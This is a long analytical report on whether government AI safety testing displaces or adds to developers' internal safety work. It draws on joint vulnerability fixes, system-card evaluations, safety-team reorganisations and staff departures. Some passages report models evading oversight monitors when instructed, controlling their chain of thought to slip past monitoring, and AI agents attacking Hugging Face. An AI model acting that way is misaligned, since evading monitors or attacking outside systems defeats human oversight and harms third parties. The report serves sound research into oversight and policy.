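Finally, the company's staff have to help the testers by preparing a version of the model with fewer safeguards, setting up secure access, explaining how the safeguards work and answering questions. This work counts as internal safety effort, but it can leave less time for the company's own tests. A team of 20 that gives a tenth of its time to outside testers has the equivalent of 18 people for everything else. That may still be worthwhile if the testers find faults that the team would have missed.

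The work of supporting outside testing also grows with the number of outside groups, unless they can share the same access and documents. Job advertisements for people to manage outside evaluations would be one sign of this added work. Another would be a system card showing that the developer skipped or shortened some of its usual tests during a period of heavy outside testing.

### Ways that testing could increase effort or make it more productive

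When an institute finds a fault, the company can repair it. When the US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, NIST announced that it would give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has since identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Each one can create work for the developer's engineers, who have to reproduce the fault, change the safeguard and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Vulnerability reports with dated fixes would be evidence of this work.

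The second case in the model also predicts that companies will put more effort into finding weaknesses before government testers arrive. This would be much harder to observe. The best evidence would be a new internal test that a company introduced because it expected an institute to examine the same weakness.

Outside testers can also check whether a company's own tests work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says one use of third-party assessments is that they can help confirm that internal methods effectively measure the relevant abilities and risks. A company that had dropped its own tests would not get this benefit.

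Shared software can reduce a company's effort while making its product safer. UK AISI develops Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, and suggest that it could become a standard for AI companies too. Better software lets each hour of work achieve more, which raises a in the model. With L/c = 10 and no government testing, raising a from 1 to 1.5 lowers the company's best level of effort from 2.30 to 1.81, but protection, a·e, rises from 2.30 to 2.71. Anyone who measured only staff time would record the drop in effort as crowding out and miss the gain in protection.

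The result reverses if a company had little reason to make an effort in the first place. With L/c = 2, the same improvement raises effort slightly, from 0.69 to 0.73. Evidence of shared software would be system cards that name Inspect, or companies that run more tests per release without adding staff.

Government expertise can also lead to more work inside a company, which has to turn that knowledge into a working safeguard. For example, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is not one of the testing institutes, on a classifier to detect misuse related to nuclear weapons. Anthropic has deployed the classifier on conversations with Claude and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

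A government review before release, such as the US framework's review of up to 30 days, could also give the company's own testers more time. This would happen only if the company had planned to release the model sooner and its staff kept testing during the wait. Internal tests dated within the review period would be consistent with this, although the company might have run them anyway.

### Joint work on safeguards in 2025

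The best direct evidence concerns repairs to flaws that government testers found. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with US CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

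OpenAI's work with UK AISI took longer. From May 2025, the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and UK AISI tested them again. The teams met about once a week. The testing led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

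Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. Because of one finding, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness, which probably took far more work than fixing the single fault. The institutes also advised the company on the evidence it needed to support its assumptions about threats, on monitoring models after release and on responding quickly to problems.

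Both accounts also show that supporting the tests took staff time. OpenAI built custom test configurations for UK AISI and changed them as results came in. Anthropic provided prototypes, models with different levels of protection, and internal documents about its safeguards and their known weaknesses. During critical phases, the company was in daily contact with the testers.

The institutes' testing does not appear to have replaced other tests of the same safeguards. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of further testing in three campaigns, some of it by outside partners. Anthropic described the institutes' work as a supplement to its bug bounty programmes, which pay members of the public to report faults. But neither company gave a figure for an earlier year, so it is unclear from their accounts whether total testing rose.

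The institutes confirmed the companies' accounts in general terms. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with providing the in-depth access that the work required. NIST wrote in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that the companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work. Both institutes referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, so the four documents contain only two detailed accounts, both from companies with an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works.

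Even so, the accounts are specific enough to make some crowding in likely. The companies repaired specific faults that identified government teams had found, and at least one repair changed the design of a safeguard. It is less clear that total effort rose, because the engineers may have put off other safety work to make the repairs. The accounts support the idea that testing creates repair work, but they mention no delayed launch and give no evidence that fear of delay made the companies test more in advance.

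### Which tests OpenAI kept for GPT-6 Astra

Companies that relied on government tests would tend to drop their own tests of the same risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence on this, because it reports outside tests alongside OpenAI's own and identifies several tests that OpenAI has retired since earlier cards.

| Risk | OpenAI's own tests | Outside testers | Changes to OpenAI's own tests |
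|---|---|---|---|
| Evading oversight | Several, including coding tasks with a hidden second instruction | UK AISI | Added a test of hidden mathematical work |
| Cyber-attacks | Four public benchmarks, two internal ones and attacks by OpenAI's experts | Irregular, a security firm; UK AISI published its results separately | Retired three; added one with newly disclosed vulnerabilities |
| Biological weapons | Four tests of help for novices and four of more advanced design abilities | SecureBio, a nonprofit | Retired two and added three |

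Government and company tests overlap most clearly in checking whether a model can evade oversight. Companies can watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. UK AISI found that when told to keep this reasoning within a set constraint, Astra did so in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought.

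OpenAI did its own testing on this subject alongside UK AISI's. UK AISI ran four tests, none of which had the model working as an agent. It could not complete its agent tests, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI ran its own agent tests and found that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to. If OpenAI had relied on UK AISI alone, its system card would have had no results on this subject for models working as agents, the setting where they can do the most damage.

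OpenAI's and UK AISI's cyber tests also differed. OpenAI mainly measured whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in specific pieces of software. UK AISI's Zero Energy range tested attacks on a whole network, but Help Net Security notes that it did not measure how much the model could help a human attacker. OpenAI had placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk in September, about three months before UK AISI published the Zero Energy results.

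OpenAI dropped some tests, but it gave reasons unrelated to the institutes. It retired two of the older cyber tests because recent models did too well on them to show further progress. One of the biology tests had a flaw that let some versions of the model infer how many correct answers there were. Another used a computer program's predictions in place of laboratory results, so a model might score well by copying the program's mistakes. A simple count of retired tests would therefore exaggerate crowding out, especially because OpenAI introduced new tests in the same areas.

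This evidence counts against the claim that a developer stops testing a risk once a government institute tests it. Government testing may still have had a smaller effect, since OpenAI might have run more tests, or spent longer on them, if UK AISI had not existed. The card also covers only one model, from a company that has worked with the institutes since 2024, and developers with newer agreements may behave differently. Anthropic also lists tests by UK AISI, CAISI and METR next to its own, but the list does not show how much work went into each test.

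OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI was unable to verify the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI instead pointed to red-teaming campaigns it had arranged with outsiders, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Those campaigns gave the company its own evidence that the fix worked, but Transformer objects that they left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

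Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without a test by UK AISI, which offers a possible comparison. Anthropic would be expected to have added tests of its own if it had been relying on the institute, and to have done less if the prospect of UK AISI finding faults had been making it work harder. But the model still went to US vetting organisations (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), and Anthropic limited access to approved users. Even a clear change in its internal tests could therefore be a response to the restricted release or the US testers rather than to the lack of UK testing.

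## Safety teams created, merged and dissolved

Between 2023 and 2026 the developers set up new safety teams, closed others and changed which executives the teams reported to. OpenAI has the most such changes on public record, partly because reporters watch its safety teams more closely than other companies'.

When a developer closed a safety team, it usually moved the members to other jobs within the company, so their authority could change even if their number stayed the same.

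### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down the same month, and by December the company had given up looking for a successor. It replaced his division with three groups, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relays a report in The Information. Safety Systems would work on the safe release of advanced models, Superalignment on future systems, and Preparedness on safety assessments. At most two of these groups were new, since Superalignment already existed.

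Of the three, Preparedness did the work most like that of the government institutes. According to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023 to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, dates the team to December 2023. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework that month, with rules on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI therefore built its own team before it could have relied on findings from UK AISI, which had opened only in November 2023 and had not yet published any test results.

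OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). The remaining members kept jobs at the company but no longer had a co-founder leading them. The team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to a report cited by Obsolete.

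Later that month, as Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior employees, among them Mądry and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The committee that would judge the models therefore included some of the people responsible for building them. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman had left it. OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why he left.

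The committee can require changes to a model's safeguards and even halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit commitments. Kolter testified during the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, and had asked for information or more data many other times. Companies seldom disclose such requests, so his testimony is unusually direct evidence that somebody at OpenAI used the authority to slow a launch. It is weaker evidence of how much authority the staff who run the tests have, because it concerns a board committee.

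Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team left the post within a year. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. Candela left the post around late March 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change at the time.

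After Candela's move, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently restructured its safety organisation, bringing all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that reviews test results. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, and members would take turns leading it for one year each, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh views. The spokesperson also said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, each focusing on an area such as abilities, evaluations or safeguards. Journalists reported the end of the preparedness team more than a year later.

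OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, two months after signing its first agreement with the US institute. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that can work autonomously and automate a wide range of human tasks. The team worked on safeguards for such systems and devised the company's five-stage scale of AI progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness*. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team to other departments.

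On 25 September 2024, a month before that closure, Altman announced a new team called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The article reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team "in recent weeks" and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became chief futurist but had left that post by August.

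*OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the closure as routine restructuring and said the members would do similar work in their new roles. The article says the team also had a more technical task, ensuring that AI systems follow human intentions when the stakes are high or someone is trying to subvert them. If Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's goals to staff and the public, closing it removed an internal advocate but little capacity to test models. The team's role also affects whether it belongs in a count of closed safety teams. TNW counts three safety structures that OpenAI has taken apart (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness) and leaves Mission Alignment out.

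### The merger of safety and research in 2026

OpenAI also moved responsibility for safety to different executives. In March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centres, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*.

In July OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who moved from head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites Wired's report of the memo. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese.

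Chen explained the change by writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so it faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired in a statement that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Within about four months, the safety teams had moved from the chief executive's direct oversight to a position under two layers of research management.

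The merger did not close any team. Heidecke's organisation, which worked on model alignment and evaluations of dangerous abilities, continued under a temporary head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, says the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. The changes continued into August, when Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" among the teams that oversee the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models.

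### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 as the new head of its Preparedness team, which he led for about five months. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

OpenAI denied this, telling several outlets in the same words that it had not disbanded the team and had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement. These leaders all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating inaccurate information and said it understood that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change to the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. TNW added the denial to its own article but noted that the Financial Times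 had not withdrawn its report. These articles do not independently confirm the denial, because each outlet got it from OpenAI.

The two accounts differ less than they appear to in the headlines. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, and Heidecke's safety systems organisation was responsible for preparedness evaluations before July 2026. The Preparedness group could therefore have lost its leader, and perhaps its status as a separate team, while most of the people who ran the tests kept doing much the same work.

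OpenAI's answer also weakens the criticism in TNW's original article that no single team now had a complete view. If the leaders for all three areas report to Jain, one executive does see the results together. But she also runs the rest of safety systems, so she may have less time than a dedicated head to study how the risks combine. Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, which matches one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement, so he may still be doing part of his old job.

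Preparedness work appears to have continued under subject leaders, without Scandinaro as its overall head. Whether it was still a team depends on details missing from OpenAI's denial, including whether these leaders and their staff share a budget and a work plan, whether Scandinaro has a successor, and who writes the joint assessment of a model that is dangerous in more than one area.

### Microsoft and Meta

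Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, before either government institute existed. The team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them to other teams in an October 2022 reorganisation, leaving about seven. It then cut the remaining positions during a much larger round of layoffs.

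People therefore lost their jobs in this closure, unlike in most of OpenAI's. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said it had added responsible AI staff there and in its product teams. Its total responsible AI staff also grew in the year after May 2023, so the ethics team's closure does not reflect the change across the company.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members would join the company's generative AI product group and that others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the former members would continue to support this work across the company. The team had covered problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users, so its work only partly overlapped with the severe risks that government institutes test for.

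Meta reorganised its AI work several more times. It combined its main AI groups into Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, then cut about 600 jobs from that division in October. Accounts of those changes mostly cover researchers and product engineers, so it is hard to trace the safety staff who had moved into the same groups two years earlier. Meta still had safety teams in 2026 and named several in its answers to the Future of Life Institute that year. It gave no headcount, so it is unclear whether they were larger or smaller than the team it had split up.

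### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

Google DeepMind mostly formed and merged teams. Google created the company in April 2023 by combining DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups. In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced AI Safety and Alignment, an organisation that combined existing safety teams with new ones and was led by Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Two months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company built its models. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own merger in 2026.

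Google DeepMind also reported growth in one part of this organisation, the AGI Safety and Alignment team. Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Dragan wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). The team worked on aligning future systems and testing current ones for dangerous abilities. The three researchers were recruiting at the time and gave no headcount, but their figures are still some of the clearest evidence of growth in a specialist safety team at any of the six developers. The growth received far less press coverage than the closure of Superalignment three months earlier.

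Anthropic had safety teams from the start, because former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety research as a central purpose. Leike joined in May 2024, within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, and said that his new team would continue the work of Superalignment. It would study how people can supervise systems more able than themselves and how AI could help with alignment research. Superalignment's closure thus contributed directly to the formation of a team at Anthropic, so counting only OpenAI's losses would miss the work that continued at Anthropic.

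By February 2025 Anthropic also had a Safeguards Research Team, which that month published a method for using classifiers to block dangerous requests. UK AISI and CAISI later tested safeguards of this kind. It is unclear whether the team began before or after Anthropic's first agreement with the US institute in August 2024. No closure of a major safety team at Anthropic stands out in the public record. Its teams may have been stable, or Anthropic may have reorganised them with little press coverage.

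xAI's arrangements are the hardest to follow. When Elon Musk launched the company in July 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, but an adviser is not a team. We found no dated account of xAI forming, merging or closing a named safety team, and the company did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. The lack of closures at xAI is therefore no sign of stability.

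### Central teams and staff spread among model builders

Several of these companies moved safety staff closer to the people who build models. Microsoft pointed to the safety staff in its product teams, Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into a product group, and Google and OpenAI put safety teams under the same management as model development. Critics say this makes the staff less independent.

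AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the reporting lines at OpenAI matter more than the number of safety leaders who have left, mainly because of the incentives they create. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, and she reports to Chen, whose main responsibility is research. If an evaluator finds a serious weakness two weeks before a launch, a manager who must also deliver the model on time has a reason to call it minor, and he may influence the evaluator's pay and next assignment. A separate team with its own route to the chief executive or the board would not remove this pressure, but it would make it harder for one manager to suppress the finding.

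A central team also makes responsibility easier to trace. TNW argues that under OpenAI's old structure, a named team was responsible for judging whether a model had become too dangerous, and regulators, reporters and employees could hold that team to account afterwards.

Supporters of integration reply that a separate safety team may see only a nearly finished product and learn about problems too late to do much about them. Engineers know what has changed in a model, which safeguards are fragile and which repairs are practical. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the company's restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

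Both arguments can be right, because a company can put its analysts beside the engineers and still leave the power to stop a release with somebody else. OpenAI partly does this. The staff who test models work under research executives, while the board's committee can halt a release. But the committee depends on what employees tell it, and its formal power is of little use if a manager softens a warning before it reaches the board. Kolter testified that the committee often asked for more data, which suggests that it did not simply accept what it received, although most of those requests probably came before the merger.

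Counting delayed releases would not show which of the two arguments is right. Suppose a fault takes four weeks to repair. A separate team that finds it two weeks before launch has to ask for a two-week delay. An analyst who works beside the engineers might find it ten weeks before launch, early enough for the company to repair it without a delay. But there would also be no delay if the analyst found the fault late and her manager persuaded her to let it pass.

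Dated internal records could distinguish between these cases. If integration works as its supporters say, safety staff should find faults earlier in a model's development than before the change, and engineers should fix more of them before the final tests. If independence has suffered, managers would overrule findings or downgrade their severity more often, and warnings in early drafts would be missing from reports to the Safety Advisory Group or the board. Other useful evidence would include who decides the pay and promotion of safety staff, how much of their week goes to other work, and whether they can contact the board without their manager's permission. Outsiders have almost none of this information for any developer.

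In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the company's critical threshold. This was one early test of whether somebody in the reorganised company could still act on a dangerous result, and evidently somebody could. However, OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only weeks earlier, and the press and legislators were already asking questions, so the company might have been cautious under almost any structure. A less publicised model with a less obvious danger would be a better test.

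### The order of changes and government agreements

OpenAI closed or broke up safety teams before and after its first testing agreement. The closures at Microsoft and Meta came before the US institute signed its first agreement with a developer. The table uses August 2024 as the first agreement date for OpenAI and Anthropic, and May 2026 for Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It is unclear when Google DeepMind and Meta began working with UK AISI.

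| Date | Developer | Change | Where the people or work went | Before or after its first government testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Microsoft | Closed its ethics and society team | Most members had moved to other teams in 2022; about seven posts cut | Before |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Formed Superalignment | New team | Before |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up Responsible AI | Mostly to generative AI products, some to infrastructure | Before any known US agreement; UK date unclear |
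| Late 2023 | OpenAI | Replaced trust and safety; formed Preparedness | Work divided among Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness | Before |
| February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Formed AI Safety and Alignment | Combined existing and new teams | Before its US agreement; UK date unclear |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Took in Google Research's responsible AI teams | Moved closer to model development | Before its US agreement; UK date unclear |
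| May 2024 | OpenAI | Closed Superalignment | Broader research | Before |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Formed the board's Safety and Security Committee | New committee | Before |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Formed a team under Jan Leike | Continued Superalignment's line of research | Before |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Formed Mission Alignment | New team | After |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Closed AGI Readiness | Other departments | After |
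| By February 2025 | Anthropic | Formed the Safeguards Research Team | New team | Unclear |
| By April 2025 | OpenAI | Brought safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group | Several teams shared preparedness work | After |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Closed Mission Alignment | Six or seven people moved to other teams | After |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Merged safety into research | Safety teams reported to Mia Glaese | After |
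| End of July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI | Disbanded Preparedness, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Subject leaders reported to Saachi Jain | After |

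## Departures of safety staff and the reasons they gave

Some safety staff left the developers instead of moving to other teams, and several publicly explained why. If managers had cut safety work because a government institute was already testing the models, some of these people would probably have complained about it.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. *Why did this AI doomer moment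 break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sutskever resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should have.

OpenAI had been making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep the equity they had already earned, a practice that became public the day after Leike left. Obsolete dates it to at least 2019 and credits Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, with exposing it. Some employees who left earlier may therefore have kept quiet about their reasons.

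Kokotajlo also gave the best-known estimate of the losses, saying in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). These people studied how to control future systems, so the estimate leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial, but did not give a figure for the number of staff.

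The estimate comes from one former employee, a critic of the company, who had left four months earlier but still had friends doing this work there. Both numbers are also rounded. A fall from 30 to 16 is 47%, but a fall from 28 to 18 would be 36%, and one from 32 to 14 would be 56%. Still, the loss was clearly large. Goldman names eight people who left after Leike and Sutskever, including co-founder John Schulman. With Leike and Sutskever, that makes ten, which would be a third of a group of 30.

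Kokotajlo described the departures as people "sort of individually giving up". He said he could not speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and was not ready for it. He also said there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AGI risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

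Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024, partly because the company's constraints on publishing had "become too much" for him. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict publication and had helped write OpenAI's rules. He also wanted more independence, and he felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his new work on AI policy.

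A count of departures would include Leike as well as people who left for other reasons. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the Superalignment team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave at the company was due to end that summer anyway. Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's safety work, left in November and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

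### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the AI companies' race towards AGI a risky gamble with humanity's future, as Fortune (2025) reported. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention, but he had not worked in safety. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself.

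Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His resignation therefore does not show that Anthropic's safety work had declined.

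The attention a resignation received did not reliably show how much it mattered for safety work. Leike had jointly led one of the industry's best-known safety teams, but his post drew far fewer views than Coxon's. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's had 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that growing public hostility to data centres had made people more receptive by the time Coxon left.

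David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, announced on 3 October 2026, concerned existing safety work. Robinson led transparency work on the safety team and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, and that AI companies should adopt the layers of backup and slow planning that nuclear plants use. Mark Chen's July memo about faster releases, quoted by PYMNTS, supports his description of the pace of launches.

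Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI responded by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. OpenAI thus answered a complaint about how careful it was partly by citing its work with outsiders. This resembles using outside testing to protect a company's reputation, although OpenAI also listed improvements of its own and did not mention government institutes.

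Two people resigned from Google DeepMind over military contracts. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, left in June 2026 after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon for classified work. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes writing a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he sent to the company's chief executive. The chief executive passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* quotes him as saying he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed. Biddle (2026) reported the other resignation, by research engineer Sofia Liguori, in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

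Turner's case shows that a company's dealings with a government can lead safety staff to leave. But the government was a customer here, and he objected to how it might use the technology.

### Whether anyone blamed government testing

The table sorts the main public explanations by type. Several people gave more than one reason, and some classifications are a matter of judgement.

| Person and developer | Departure | Main stated reason | Type |
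|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly near AGI | Other: trust in the company |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Products came before safety; too little computing power | Commercial priorities; lack of resources |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Publishing constraints; wanted to work on policy outside the industry | Limits on publishing; independence |
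| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Made public January 2025 | Danger of the race to AGI | Other: pace of development |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Warned that the world was in peril | Other: general danger |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | Pentagon contract | Other: military use |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic (not safety staff) | September 2026 | Race to self-improving AI | Other: pace of development |
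| David Robinson, OpenAI | Made public October 2026 | Too little care between rapid launches | Commercial priorities |
| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind (research engineer) | Reported October 2026 | Military contracts | Other: military use |

In published accounts, none of the nine named government testing as a reason for leaving or blamed it for a cut in internal safety work. Two of those who left OpenAI wanted more outside oversight. Brundage called on Congress to "robustly fund" the US institute so the government could think more clearly about AI policy. Kokotajlo said the plan in 2022 had been to evaluate long-term risks, get voluntary commitments from companies and use the results as a template for regulation. He saw OpenAI's opposition to a California safety bill as a betrayal of that plan.

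This makes it unlikely that companies openly told these staff that government testers would replace them. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that government testing gradually crowded out companies' own safety work. An executive could decide not to fund three new safety posts because UK AISI was testing the same risk, and the researchers might never learn why.

The timing also suggests that government testing did not cause OpenAI's loss of safety staff in 2024. Most of the departures in Kokotajlo's estimate came before OpenAI signed its first agreement with the US institute that August, and UK AISI published its first pre-deployment evaluation of an OpenAI model in December. OpenAI could have cut safety work in anticipation of government testing, or in response to unpublished British tests, but Leike's complaint that products took priority over safety is a simpler explanation, and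 he led the affected team.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment, and Izmailov had moved from that team to research on reasoning. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Because OpenAI made the decision, the dismissals do not show that either researcher had lost faith in the company's safety work.

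Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers. Tomek Korbak was on the safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. All three wanted AI companies to preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

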